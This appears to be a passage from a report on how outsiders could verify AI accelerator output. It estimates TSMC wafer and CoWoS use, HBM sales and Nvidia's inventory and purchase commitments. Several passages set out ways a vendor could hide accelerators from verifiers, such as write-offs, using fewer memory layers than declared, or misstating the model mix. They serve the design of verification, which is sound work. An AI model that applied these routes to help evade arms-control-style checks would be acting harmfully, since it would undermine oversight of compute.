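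Capacity is also different from output. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used 98 percent of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99 percent in the first quarter of 2025. After TSMC expanded, the share fell to between 83 and 86 percent for the rest of 2025. The drop could reflect idle new lines, untracked customers, or production for a customer the foundry didn't declare, and the published figures would be the same in each case.

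The tight quarters leave less room for hidden production, but timing errors also matter most in them, because the residual is close to zero. In many of the simulation's draws for the first quarter of 2025, the four designers used more CoWoS than existed. Epoch AI puts the probability of that impossible result at approximately zero for 2025 as a whole, so it trusts the annual residual more.

### Where analysts disagree

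Epoch AI compared its CoWoS estimates with those of the bank JP Morgan, in wafers per year:

| Designer | Year | Epoch AI | JP Morgan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2024 | 187,000 | 192,000 |
| AMD | 2024 | 49,000 | 45,000 |
| AMD | 2025 | 55,000 | 52,000 |
| Google | 2024 | 51,000 | 70,000 |
| Google | 2025 | 81,000 | 96,000 |

Epoch AI's and JP Morgan's wafer estimates are within 10 percent of each other for Nvidia and AMD. For Google, JP Morgan's figure is 37 percent higher in 2024 and 19 percent higher in 2025. The most likely explanation is that JP Morgan counts everything packaged for Broadcom, which designs chips for other companies besides Google, possibly including Meta. JP Morgan doesn't publish its method, so Epoch AI couldn't confirm this. Global Semi Research estimated about 80,000 wafers for Google in 2025, almost the same as Epoch AI's estimate.

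The 15,000-wafer difference in 2025 would be enough to make nearly 200,000 accelerators the size of the B200. It may come from two definitions of the customer rather than an error. A declaration would have to specify whether Broadcom or Google reports the TPUs. Otherwise, a verifier could count some accelerators twice and miss others.

Analysts may use the same sources, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems. For example, Epoch AI takes several of its capacity figures from the trade site SemiWiki, and also cites SemiWiki's estimates of AMD's and Google's shares of CoWoS to support its own. If SemiWiki's capacity figures are wrong, both sets of shares could be wrong.

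Some accelerators might also bypass CoWoS. SemiAnalysis' *Chipbook* (2026) reports rising exports of Korean memory to Malaysia and links them to Intel, which is expanding its own advanced packaging there. Epoch AI could reasonably treat CoWoS as the only important route in 2024 and 2025, but a verifier checking later years would need to add Intel's packaging output.

### What TSMC's 2026 results change

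Epoch AI's component estimates end with 2025, but its method can be applied roughly to TSMC's later results. The table below assumes that wafers still bring in 85 percent of total revenue and that prices haven't changed since 2025. The first-quarter revenue figure is from TSMC (2026), and the third-quarter figure is from *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* (Nordqvist, 2026).

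| Quarter of 2026 | Total revenue | 5 nm share | 3 nm share | Implied 5 nm wafers | Implied 3 nm wafers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $35.90 billion | 36% | 25% | 630,000 | 380,000 |
| Second | $40.20 billion | 33% | 30% | 640,000 | 510,000 |
| Third | $46.72 billion | 28% | 33% | 640,000 | 660,000 |

The implied number of 5-nanometer wafers hardly changed even though their share of revenue fell, because TSMC's total revenue grew. The 3-nanometer count rose by more than 70 percent in two quarters, if the price held. If TSMC had raised its prices by 5 percent at the start of the year, the table would overstate the nine months' output by about 165,000 wafers. A verifier using the old prices might then accuse an honest vendor of hiding accelerators made from these nonexistent wafers.

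TSMC's revenue breakdown by product type doesn't identify the buyers of the extra 3-nanometer wafers. In the October earnings call, transcribed in 张's *台积电法说会* (2026), TSMC said that high-performance computing had grown 22 percent in a quarter and made up 68 percent of revenue. That category includes accelerators but also ordinary processors and networking chips, and TSMC said that AI was raising demand for those too.

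TSMC also said on the call that it is converting 5-nanometer equipment in Taiwan to 3-nanometer production and shifting capacity between its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometer lines. A declaration that listed each plant's capacity by node could therefore be out of date within months, and an honest foundry would then appear to make more 3-nanometer wafers than its declared capacity allowed. The 2-nanometer node, whose wafer price is also unknown, accounted for 3 percent of wafer revenue in the second quarter and 8 percent in the third, and Epoch AI's model doesn't include it.

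TSMC forecast revenue of $52.3 billion to $54.3 billion for the last quarter, according to Nordqvist. That would bring the year's total to about $176 billion. Growth makes the verifier's task harder, because a 5 percent error covers more wafers each year while 100,000 hidden accelerators need the same number as before. The uncertainty about packaging is growing too. Analysts expect TSMC to have capacity for 90,000 to 110,000 CoWoS wafers a month by the end of 2026. Averaging those figures with the estimates for the end of 2025 gives 930,000 to 1.11 million wafers for 2026. The difference of 180,000 wafers is twice as large as in 2025 and would be enough for 2.3 million B200s.

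## Comparing memory makers' HBM sales with accelerator output

Checks on logic wafers and packaging both depend on TSMC reporting honestly, but HBM comes mostly from SK hynix, Samsung and Micron. Fortune (2026) reports that every major AI processor contains HBM. Phones and ordinary computers use cheaper memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used about 90 percent of the world's HBM by value in 2025, up from about 66 percent in 2024.

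Each working B200 uses about $3,500 of HBM, including the memory lost in failed packages. The 100,000 hidden B200s from the earlier examples would need $350 million worth, or 1 percent of the HBM sold in 2025, which is close to their share of CoWoS capacity and about three times their share of 5-nanometer logic. In the last quarter of 2025, the four designers used an estimated 97 percent of the HBM supply, leaving about $340 million, all of which the hidden accelerators would have needed. HBM would therefore be an excellent check if outsiders could measure the market that precisely, but the memory makers publish too little.

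### What the memory makers disclose

HBM is a stacked form of DRAM, the working memory in phones and computers, and memory makers usually report it as part of their DRAM sales. When they disclose figures for HBM alone, some are amounts, some are shares and others are growth rates. In 2026 they were selling the HBM3E and HBM4 generations.

| Company | Quarter | What it disclosed about HBM |
|---|---|---|
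| SK hynix | Third quarter of 2024 | Sales up more than 70% in a quarter; about 30% of DRAM revenue |
| SK hynix | Fourth quarter of 2024 | 40% of DRAM revenue |
| Micron | Fiscal second quarter of 2025 | Revenue above $1 billion |
| Micron | Fiscal third quarter of 2025 | Revenue up nearly 50% in a quarter |
| Micron | Fiscal fourth quarter of 2025 | Revenue of nearly $2 billion |
| SK hynix | Third quarter of 2025 | Sold out since 2023 |
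| SK hynix | Third quarter of 2026 | HBM4 expected to pass HBM3E in shipments and revenue in the next quarter |
| Samsung | Third quarter of 2026 | HBM4 revenue more than tripled in a quarter and reached 60% of HBM revenue |

Epoch AI collected the 2024 revenue shares and Micron's figures. The 70 percent growth rate comes from SK hynix's release, which TechPowerUp reproduced. The later entries come from *[Conference Call] SK Hynix* (The Asia Business Daily, 2025), *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026), and *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상" [DS 컨콜종합]* (권, 2026).

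Micron's figures are the most useful because two of them are amounts of money. Samsung's figures for 2026 are only ratios. HBM4 made up 60% of its HBM revenue in the third quarter and brought in more than three times as much as in the quarter before, but outsiders can't convert these ratios into dollars. Samsung's total memory revenue doesn't help much, because it is three times the value of all companies' HBM sales in 2025. It was 140.7 trillion won, according to 박 (2026), in *삼성전자, 분기 영업익 100조 돌파…메모리 매출만 140.7조*, or about $106 billion at the exchange rate Nam used for SK hynix.

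SK hynix, the largest HBM maker, may have stopped disclosing HBM's share of its DRAM revenue, the number a verifier would most want. In July 2026 it filed a prospectus to sell shares in the United States. Mellor (2026) noted in *SK Hynix IPO filing offers limited window into its business* that the prospectus separates DRAM from NAND, the memory used for storage, but doesn't separate HBM from other DRAM. SK hynix could still give the share in remarks to investors, so the omission doesn't prove a change in policy.

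### From one company's sales to the whole market

Because the disclosures are incomplete, Epoch AI estimates the market from whichever company provides the best evidence in each quarter:

*M* = *R* ÷ *s*

*M* is the value of all HBM sold in the quarter, *R* is one company's HBM revenue and *s* is that company's share of the market. For SK hynix, Epoch AI calculates *R* by multiplying the company's DRAM revenue by the fraction that comes from HBM. For Micron, it uses the HBM revenue that the company discloses. The market shares come from Counterpoint Research, a market research firm.

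Epoch AI estimates that the HBM market was worth $9.5 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Micron's HBM revenue of nearly $2 billion implies that total if its market share was 21 percent. If its share was 20 percent, the market was worth almost $10 billion, and the extra HBM would be enough for about 130,000 B200s. A one-point error matters less for a company with a larger share. Counterpoint put SK hynix's share at 58 percent, according to StorageNewsletter, and a one-point error there would change the estimate by about $165 million, enough HBM for about 47,000 B200s.

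Analysts' estimates of SK hynix's share of the HBM market differ by more than one percentage point. Mellor cites an estimate of 56.4 percent from the research firm IDC, while Fortune puts the share at roughly 60 percent. For a given SK hynix revenue, using the higher share makes the estimated market 6 percent smaller. In a $35 billion market, the difference is $2.1 billion, enough to buy the HBM for 600,000 B200s.

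SK hynix also reports its revenue in won, which an analyst has to convert into dollars. SK hynix's *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1* (2026), a version of its prospectus, gives an average rate of 1,363 won per dollar for 2024 and a year-end rate of 1,478, which is 8 percent higher. For the last quarter of 2024, using one rate instead of the other would change the estimated market by about $600 million.

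Annual totals are more reliable than the quarterly estimates. Micron estimated the HBM market at about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to $18.4 billion and $35.1 billion. But Epoch AI checked its quarterly figures against Micron's totals, so the match isn't independent confirmation. For 2025, Goldman Sachs estimated $36 billion, and Mellor cites an estimate of $33 billion from the research firm Gartner. The $3 billion difference between those two estimates would buy enough HBM for about 860,000 B200s. SK hynix uses Gartner and IDC data in its prospectus but warns investors that it hasn't verified the data.

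Some estimates are also circular. Mellor multiplies Gartner's $33 billion by IDC's 56.4 percent to estimate that SK hynix earned $18.6 billion from HBM in 2025. A verifier who divided that revenue by the same share would get Gartner's figure back.

Growth rates provide a separate check. SK hynix's HBM sales rose by more than 70 percent in the third quarter of 2024, while Epoch AI's estimate of the HBM market rose by 40 percent, from $3.5 billion to $4.9 billion. Both figures can be right only if SK hynix's share of the market rose by about a fifth in three months, for example from 50 to 61 percent. If its share had stayed the same, the market would have been worth about $6 billion.

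A more serious problem for a verifier is that the method can miss undeclared sales altogether. Suppose SK hynix sells $60 million of HBM in a market of $100 million, and Samsung then sells another $10 million to a secret buyer. SK hynix's true share falls to 54.5 percent. If Counterpoint doesn't learn of the sale, it still reports 60 percent, so the formula still gives $100 million and the residual doesn't change, even though Samsung may have recorded the revenue correctly. Adding up the HBM revenue of all three companies would avoid this, but all three would have to publish it.

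### From accelerators to HBM

On the other side of the comparison, Epoch AI calculates how much HBM the known accelerators used:

*C* = *N* × *h* × *g* ÷ *z*

Here *C* is the value of the HBM, which is the number of gigabytes from the earlier formula (*hN* ÷ *z*) multiplied by *g*, the price per gigabyte. For one B200, a price of about $15 per gigabyte and a packaging yield of 83 percent give the $3,500 used above. Repeating this for every type of chip and adding the memory in inventory gives $12.1 billion for the four designers in 2024 and $31.5 billion in 2025. Nvidia accounted for about $24.3 billion of the 2025 total.

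The residual for 2025 is therefore about $3.5 billion, but it is the difference between two much larger numbers, so a small error in either could account for all of it. If the true price per gigabyte was 10 percent higher than Epoch AI assumed, the four designers used $34.7 billion of HBM and almost nothing was left over. A price error wouldn't cancel out, because the market estimate comes from revenue rather than a price per gigabyte.

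The verifier also needs to know how many of each accelerator model the vendor sold. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, 50% more than the B200. The memory in one million B300s would be enough for 1.5 million B200s, so a vendor that overstated the share of B300s in its sales could hide a large number of B200s. Nvidia doesn't publish sales by model.

Epoch AI's simulation gives about a 5 percent chance that the four designers used more HBM in 2025 than the total supply in its model, compared with almost no chance for CoWoS. The research firm TrendForce also estimated each designer's share of HBM consumption. The two sets of estimates nearly match for Nvidia (68 and 69 percent), but the four designers' shares total 95 percent in TrendForce's estimates and 90 percent in Epoch AI's, so TrendForce leaves half as much HBM unattributed. The difference is about $1.75 billion of HBM, enough for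 500,000 B200s.

Estimates for single quarters are even less certain. In the last quarter of 2025, the market was worth an estimated $11.2 billion and the residual was about $340 million. If that estimate assumed a 58 percent share for SK hynix and the true share was 57 percent, the residual would be more than $530 million. At 60 percent, it would disappear. Epoch AI warns that the estimate for this quarter is also sensitive to its assumptions about Nvidia's inventory.

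### The HBM that went to China

In at least one case, the residual included a large flow of HBM that Epoch AI's model didn't track. On December 2, 2024, the US government announced controls on HBM exports to China and gave companies until December 31 to comply. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimate that Samsung exported seven million stacks of HBM to China between those dates. Samsung had failed to get its HBM into Western accelerators, so it sold to Chinese customers, who passed the HBM on to Huawei for its Ascend accelerators. Counting earlier sales, other suppliers and indirect routes, they estimate that China obtained 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs.

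Epoch AI doesn't track Huawei, so HBM bought for Huawei is part of the residual. In the fourth quarter of 2024, the residual was 36 percent of the market, or about $2.65 billion. In the next quarter, after the controls took effect, it fell to 15 percent, or about $940 million.

To see whether the exports could explain this, Epoch AI converted the seven million stacks into dollars. It assumed that most were 16-gigabyte stacks of HBM2E, an older generation, because Huawei's Ascend 910B has 64 gigabytes in four stacks. At $12 to $15 per gigabyte, the stacks would have cost $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion, or between half and two-thirds of the residual. Subtracting this amount leaves a residual of 13 to 17 percent of the market, about the same as in the next quarter. If Samsung had instead shipped 24-gigabyte stacks, they would have cost $2.0 billion to $2.5 billion and explained nearly the whole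 residual.

The fit is good, but the earlier quarters make it less impressive. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used roughly 64 to 68 percent of HBM throughout 2024, which implies the following residuals:

| Quarter | Estimated market | Residual as share of market | Residual in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2024 | $2.5 billion | 32–36% | $0.8–0.9 billion |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $3.5 billion | 32–36% | $1.1–1.3 billion |
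| Third quarter of 2024 | $4.9 billion | 32–36% | $1.6–1.8 billion |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $7.5 billion | 36% | $2.65 billion |
| First quarter of 2025 | $6.5 billion | 15% | $0.94 billion |

The residual grew by about $1 billion in the fourth quarter, but the market grew too, and the residual's share of it rose by at most four percentage points. A verifier tracking that share would have had no reason to investigate that quarter. If the untracked buyers had kept their usual share, the residual would have been $2.4 billion to $2.7 billion without any rush to stockpile.

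The fall at the start of 2025 stands out more. Timing could still explain part of it, because Epoch AI counts HBM when it enters packaging. If Nvidia received memory in December and TSMC packaged it in January, the residual would be too large in one quarter and too small in the next. Adding the two quarters removes this error and gives a residual of $3.6 billion, or 26 percent. But the combined figure can't show a rush to buy in December.

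The order of events also weakens the case. SemiAnalysis published its estimate of the exports in September 2025, and Epoch AI published its component data in 2026, so Epoch AI had an explanation before it had a residual to explain. Without that explanation, it could have attributed the $2.65 billion to other causes, such as an untracked American buyer or an error in the model, because the residual doesn't identify a buyer or a country. Epoch AI calls the residual a "meaningful but imperfect signal", which seems right for a figure that agrees with a known event but didn't lead anyone to it. A stronger test would be to publish the residual each quarter, flag unusual values before anyone knows their cause, and count how many turn out to come from a real buyer.

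Samsung also had little reason to hide these sales, since it made them before the deadline. A company breaking an agreement would try to keep such sales out of its accounts, which would be easier with a smaller quantity. Seven million stacks would be enough for 1.75 million Ascend 910Bs. A secret program with 100,000 of these chips would need only 400,000 stacks, worth $77 million to $96 million, or about 1 percent of the market in that quarter.

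HBM sales may be easier to detect in the accounts of smaller companies than in those of memory makers. Patel and colleagues report that after the controls took effect, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday supplied China with non-functional chips that carried HBM. They believe this trade stopped after they exposed it, citing the companies' return to normal revenue. The sales visibly raised revenue at these much smaller companies, but would have been hard to notice in Samsung's accounts. A verifier could therefore look for sudden jumps in revenue at distributors and chip design firms, as well as comparing totals for the whole market.

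### Higher prices and longer contracts

Memory prices rose sharply in 2026, which makes revenue a poorer guide to the quantity of memory sold. SK hynix (2026) reported revenue of 104.6 trillion won for the third quarter, more than four times as much as a year earlier. *SK海力士 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 173.68 万亿韩元* (杨, 2026) attributes the record partly to rising prices for the company's main products. *三星电子财报会实录* (黄, 2026) reports that Samsung's average DRAM price rose by 20 percent in that quarter, while shipments grew by only a low to mid single-digit percentage. If shipments grew by 3 percent, DRAM revenue grew by about 24 percent, and a verifier who still used the previous quarter's price would wrongly conclude that Samsung had shipped about 24 percent more DRAM.

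Some of that increase may come from a shift toward HBM rather than from higher prices for the same product. HBM costs much more per gigabyte than ordinary DRAM, so the average price rises when HBM makes up more of the shipments. Samsung was expanding its HBM4 sales at the time, and its average price combines both effects.

Price changes in ordinary DRAM can also distort estimates of HBM revenue. Culpium's *What SK Hynix's IPO Prospectus Doesn't Tell You* estimates that HBM brought in around 40 percent of SK hynix's DRAM revenue in 2025, although it made up only around 8 percent of the bits shipped. Suppose HBM brings in $40 million and other DRAM brings in $60 million. If revenue from other DRAM doubles because its price doubles, total DRAM revenue rises to $160 million and HBM's share falls to 25 percent. A verifier who still assumed 40 percent would estimate HBM revenue at $64 million,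 60 percent too high.

Culpium's figures may show how quickly such ratios go out of date. It says that HBM costs five times as much per bit as standard DRAM, but its two estimates for 2025 imply a multiple of nearly eight. The lower multiple may describe the summer of 2026, after standard DRAM had become more expensive.

Long-term contracts add a different uncertainty. According to Nam, SK hynix has signed agreements with 14 major customers that cover more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028. *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026) reports that these agreements usually last five years, keep the price within an agreed range and include deposits. According to 권, Samsung has signed ten large customers, is negotiating with ten more and aims to cover 60 to 70 percent of its 2030 capacity. Both companies' agreements cover memory in general, and some of Samsung's are with makers of phones,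 cars and network equipment.

Neither company has published its price ranges. Suppose a contract allows $13 to $17 per gigabyte and the seller reports $1.5 billion in revenue from it. The buyer could have received anything from 88 million to 115 million gigabytes, and the difference is enough for more than 115,000 B200s. A market price wouldn't be enough to determine the quantity, because two customers could pay different prices for the same memory in the same quarter. A customer may also pay a deposit long before it receives any memory. An inspector who could read the contracts would know the price ranges, and with the invoices could calculate the exact quantities.

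The shortage removes one innocent explanation for a residual, because a memory maker that can't meet demand has little reason to keep finished HBM in a warehouse. According to 董, SK hynix told investors that customers wanted more than twice as much HBM as it could supply, and that its DRAM and HBM capacity was effectively sold out through 2029. Buyers, however, have more reason to order early and store what they receive, and Nvidia's memory commitments had reached $160 billion by the summer of 2026.

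The shortage is also changing how much memory goes into each accelerator. Some customers are switching from stacks with 12 layers of memory chips to stacks with 8, according to 董, and SK hynix's managers described this as a way to get more stacks from the same total capacity. They added that the next generation, HBM4E, will have more capacity per layer, which makes up for much of the reduction. With the same type of memory chip, though, the layers in two 12-layer stacks would make three 8-layer ones. A vendor could declare accelerators with 12-layer stacks, build them with 8-layer stacks, and have enough memory left over for one undeclared accelerator for every two it declared. Its HBM purchases would match its declaration exactly, so a verifier would have to check the memory in a sample of the accelerators that customers received.

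## Reading accelerator vendors' inventory and purchase obligations

A vendor may buy memory months before it sells the accelerator that contains it. Until the sale, the memory, the partly finished chips and the completed accelerators all count as inventory. A verifier who looks only at sales will miss this inventory, so a warehouse is an obvious place to keep undeclared accelerators. Nvidia and AMD both publish the value of their inventory every quarter, using the same three categories.

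### What each category of inventory has used up

The table follows the assumptions in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the document behind its component model.

| Category | What it contains | Logic wafers used | CoWoS used | HBM used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw materials | Components received but not yet used | No | No | Yes |
| Work in process | Chips and components partway through production | Yes | By about 70% | By about 70% |
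| Finished goods | Completed accelerators not yet sold | Yes | Yes | Yes |

HBM in raw materials counts as used because the memory maker has already sold it. Epoch AI assumes HBM makes up 30 to 70 percent of the value of the raw materials for accelerators, with a median of 50 percent. The rest is mostly substrates and power components.

A chip enters work in process when Nvidia receives its dies from TSMC. Testing and cutting take one to four weeks, and packaging, assembly and final tests take about eight more. If dies arrive at a steady rate, between 67 and 89 percent of the chips in work in process have reached the packaging stage at any moment. Epoch AI's median estimate is 70 percent, near the bottom of that range, and its estimates run from 55 to 82 percent. Nvidia doesn't publish the actual share.

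A company's reported inventory covers the goods it owns, wherever they are. TSMC does the packaging, so an inspector at a TSMC plant could find unfinished chips that are on Nvidia's balance sheet. A declaration of stocks would need a rule on whether the owner or the plant's operator reports them.

### Nvidia's inventory in 2026

In its quarterly filing for July 2026, Nvidia reported $31.6 billion of inventory, including $13.4 billion of work in process. *Nvidia's inventory build shifts upstream as memory costs bite* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that raw materials and work in process together made up 78 percent of the total. The other two July figures in the table are calculated from that percentage.

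| Category | January 25, 2026 | July 26, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw materials | $3.8 billion | about $11.3 billion |
| Work in process | $8.8 billion | $13.4 billion |
| Finished goods | $8.8 billion | about $6.9 billion |
| Total | $21.4 billion | $31.6 billion |

Nvidia's inventory rose by $10.2 billion in six months. All of the growth was in components and unfinished chips, while finished goods fell by nearly $2 billion. A year earlier, raw materials and work in process had made up only 42 percent of inventory. Hsiao links the change to Nvidia's purchases of scarce memory for Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. A verifier who divided the increase by the $6,400 cost of a B200 would wrongly conclude that Nvidia had 1.6 million more accelerators in stock.

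Nvidia doesn't break these balances down by product. Epoch AI assumes that data center accelerators account for 70 to 80 percent of them, because that is roughly their share of Nvidia's revenue. At 75 percent, January's raw materials would include $0.9 billion to $2.0 billion of HBM, depending on how much of the category is memory, which would be enough for 295,000 to 690,000 B200s. The July balance is harder to convert into a chip count because memory prices rose between January and July. Raw materials tripled in value, but the quantity of memory probably grew by less.

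When TSMC adds the memory, the value of a B200 in work in process rises from about $900 to about $5,900, including an allowance for failed packages. If 75 percent of January's work in process was for accelerators, all of them B200s, and 70 percent of those had reached packaging, there were 1.5 million. Epoch AI's range for the share that had reached packaging gives 1.8 million at 55 percent and 1.3 million at 82 percent. The true number was probably lower, because Epoch AI thinks most of these chips were B300s, which cost more.

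A hidden stock of 100,000 B200s would add $640 million to finished goods, or 7 percent of the January balance. An inspector could find it by counting the accelerators, but the published balance alone would look normal.

### The purchases equation

The earlier estimate of Nvidia's purchases in the quarter to April 2026 used the stock equation in money, which can be written as:

*I* = *C* + (*S*₁ − *S*₀)

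*I* is the inflow, the cost of everything added to inventory during the quarter. *C* is the cost of revenue, and *S*₀ and *S*₁ are the opening and closing inventory.

Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2026 Results* gives a cost of revenue of $17.03 billion for the three months to January 25, 2026. Inventory rose by $1.62 billion, from $19.78 billion (according to Game Industry Library's summary) to $21.40 billion. Adding this increase to the cost of revenue gives an inflow of about $18.65 billion.

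The same calculation gives roughly $19.9 billion for the previous quarter, using the opening inventory of $15.0 billion that Boardroom Alpha reports. Nvidia's cost of revenue rose 12 percent between the two quarters, but its inflow fell 6 percent, so a verifier who assumed that purchases followed sales would have wrongly expected the inflow to rise. The inflow then rose to $24.9 billion in the quarter to April and about $29.9 billion in the quarter to July.

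Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's accelerators used $13.4 billion of components in the last calendar quarter of 2025, about $5.3 billion less than the January inflow. The difference would pay for the components for about 820,000 B200s, but Nvidia's other products probably account for most of it.

Networking equipment brought in $11.0 billion of revenue that quarter. If its cost was 25 percent of revenue, the company-wide average, it accounts for $2.7 billion of the gap. Graphics cards, automotive chips and other products brought in $5.8 billion, which implies another $1.5 billion of costs at the same rate. Servers and other rack equipment could account for much of the remaining $1.1 billion or so, because Epoch AI leaves them out and includes only a fixed amount per accelerator for the circuit board and power components. Nvidia's cost of revenue also includes $117 million of stock compensation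 and acquisition-related costs, which are not component purchases.

This explanation depends on a guess about costs, because Nvidia doesn't publish profit margins by product line. If networking costs were 30 percent of networking revenue instead of 25, they would account for another $550 million, the production cost of 86,000 B200s. A verifier couldn't distinguish that error from a hidden program of nearly the same size.

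Nvidia's quarter also ran from October 27 to January 25, while Epoch AI's estimate covers October to December. If purchases were spread evenly within each of Nvidia's quarters, the inflow for October to December would be $19.2 billion, and the gap would be larger. The different dates therefore don't explain the gap unless deliveries were unusually heavy in January. Epoch AI also assigns all of January's work in process to the last calendar quarter. It notes that this may make its estimate for that quarter too high, and correcting it would widen the gap further.

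The inflow and Epoch AI's estimate both depend on Nvidia's inventory, because Epoch AI uses the January inventory to estimate which components Nvidia had used by the end of 2025. If Nvidia had left $640 million of finished accelerators out of its inventory, the inflow would have been $640 million too low. Epoch AI's estimate would also have been too low, so the gap between the two would have changed by less than $640 million.

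The equation can also include goods that never arrived. In the first half of fiscal 2026, which ended in July 2025, Nvidia added $3.1 billion to its cost of revenue for excess purchase obligations, meaning goods it had agreed to buy but no longer expected to need. A verifier would have to subtract such charges from the inflow. In the first half of fiscal 2027, these charges were $501 million, or about 1 percent of the inflow.

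### Unsold H20s and H200s

The H20 write-down is the best test so far of estimating the number of accelerators from the value of inventory. Dividing the $1.9 billion of H20 inventory by Epoch AI's estimate of 600,000 to 700,000 chips, which matches separate reports, gives a production cost of $2,700 to $3,200 per chip. The test worked because the $1.9 billion covered a single product, whereas Nvidia's ordinary inventory balances combine many products with different costs.

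Nvidia's total H20 charge of $4.5 billion covered purchase obligations as well as inventory, according to *Nvidia 10-Q for period ended October 26, 2025*, a set of notes on that filing. Part of it was therefore for goods that Nvidia had promised to buy but hadn't received. An outsider could easily have mistaken the whole charge for inventory, which would imply 1.4 million to 1.7 million chips at the same unit cost.

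The unsold H20s also show how much production can be missing from sales figures. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 350,000 H20s in the last quarter of 2024 and about the same number in the first quarter of 2025, and assumes that Nvidia completed 78 percent of the unsold ones between December and March. If both figures are right, Nvidia made H20s about twice as fast as it sold them during those four months, and a verifier using sales alone would have missed about half of the output.

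A vendor can still sell chips it has written off. AMD wrote down $800 million of its MI308X accelerators in 2025, then reversed $360 million of that when it received export licenses and sold some of them. Nvidia also reversed $180 million of its H20 charge the quarter after taking it. Until they are sold, working accelerators can sit in a warehouse with a book value of zero, so dividing inventory value by unit cost would leave them out of the count.

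A vendor could therefore hide good accelerators by writing them off, much as it could by reporting them as failed packages. Writing off 100,000 B200s would raise its cost of revenue by $640 million and lower its inventory by the same amount, so the purchases equation would still balance.

The second large stock was H200s. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 of them at the end of 2025 and probably intended to sell them to Chinese customers once the US government allowed it. Using Epoch AI's figure of $3,480 for the production cost of each chip, they would account for about $2.4 billion of the $8.8 billion of finished goods in January.

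The balance is large enough to contain the reported 700,000 H200s, which makes the report plausible but doesn't confirm it. The same balance could also contain 2.5 million H200s or 1.4 million B200s. Epoch AI subtracts the reported H200s and assigns the rest to Blackwell accelerators, so its estimate relies on the report rather than testing it. A second balance for H200s alone would test the report, as the write-down did for the H20.

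### What Nvidia has promised to buy

Nvidia's supply commitments have grown much faster than its sales. The last column of the table shows the commitments divided by the cost of revenue for the quarter just ended.

| Quarter ending | Supply commitments | Cost of revenue | Commitments in quarters of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $50.3 billion | $15.2 billion | 3.3 |
| January 2026 | $95.2 billion | $17.0 billion | 5.6 |
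| April 2026 | $119 billion | $20.5 billion | 5.8 |
| July 2026 | $279 billion | $24.1 billion | 11.6 |
| October 2026 | $390 billion | $29.2 billion | 13.4 |

The October 2025 commitments come from Boardroom Alpha and the October 2026 ones from secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The last cost-of-revenue figure follows from Nvidia's revenue of $115.8 billion and gross margin of 74.8 percent.

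These commitments are only part of what Nvidia has promised to spend. Its July total was $366 billion, including $87 billion for cloud services, data center leases, equity investments and capital spending. For October, Shilov gives a total of $540 billion that includes commitments to customers. A verifier should use the $390 billion, because the rest isn't for components.

Nvidia says the supply commitments are for data center systems, "primarily memory and manufacturing facilities", and cover current and future products. It doesn't give a separate total for memory. The $160 billion of memory commitments in Tom's Hardware's headline equals the rise in all supply commitments between April and July, so the headline may refer to that increase rather than to Nvidia's total memory commitments. If the whole increase was for memory, it was more than four times the value of the world's HBM sales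 in 2025. Some of it could also be for kinds of memory other than HBM, because the commitments cover whole systems and not just accelerators.

Not all of these purchase obligations are firm. Nvidia's agreements let suppliers buy materials according to criteria Nvidia sets, and in some cases Nvidia can cancel, reschedule or adjust an agreement before placing a firm order, though changes may cost it money. Nvidia doesn't disclose how much of the total it could still change. By October 2025, it had recorded a liability of $2.77 billion for purchases it expected not to need, according to the notes on that quarter's filing.

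Even a firm commitment isn't evidence that anyone has made a chip. Between April and July 2026, Nvidia's commitments rose by $160 billion, while its inflow was only about $30 billion. The commitments change according to this equation:

*O*₁ = *O*₀ + *A* − *G* − *X*

A vendor's purchase commitments at the end of a period are *O*₁ = *O*₀ + *A* − *G* − *X*, where *O*₀ is its commitments at the start, *A* is new commitments, *G* is what it receives or pays for under existing commitments, and *X* is what it cancels. Nvidia publishes only *O*₀ and *O*₁. Its commitments rose by $111 billion from July to October. If it received $30 billion of goods under existing commitments and canceled nothing, it must have made $141 billion of new commitments. If it received $31 billion, it must have made $142 billion. The published totals would be the same in both cases, although the extra $1 billion would pay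 for more than 150,000 B200s.

The timing of the commitments is more useful. Of the $279 billion in July, $92 billion was due in the second half of fiscal 2027, which ends in January 2027. Another $87 billion was due in fiscal 2028, $88 billion in fiscal 2029, and the remaining $12 billion in later years.

Nvidia seems unlikely to use all $92 billion in that half-year. Its cost of revenue was $29.2 billion in the first of the two quarters. According to secwatch.observer, Nvidia forecast revenue of about $130 billion and a gross margin of 71 to 72 percent for the second, which implies a cost of about $37 billion. The total for the half-year would be about $66 billion, $26 billion less than the commitments due. If all $92 billion paid for goods that arrived on time, inventory would rise from $31.6 billion to nearly $58 billion. Otherwise, some of the money must be for things that don't enter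 inventory, such as manufacturing capacity, or Nvidia must have postponed some deliveries.

A verifier could use this schedule to decide when to look more closely. If deliveries fell due but neither inventory nor cost of revenue rose, the vendor would have to explain where the goods went. With the contracts, the verifier could check whether the vendor had canceled the deliveries, delayed them or sent them to an undeclared factory. Without the contracts, the schedule is too coarse to reveal a small program, because the components for 100,000 B200s cost less than 0.2 percent of Nvidia's $390 billion in commitments.

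Prepayments create a different mismatch. In October 2025, Nvidia had $3.5 billion in prepaid supply and capacity agreements, according to the notes to that filing. It had not yet received the goods, so these payments were not part of its inventory. Nvidia records advances from its own customers as deferred revenue and counts them as sales only later. If its suppliers do the same, Nvidia's payments in a quarter can exceed the sales its suppliers report, even when nobody is hiding anything. A verifier should therefore compare the deliveries that each side reports and record advances separately.

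### AMD's mixed inventory

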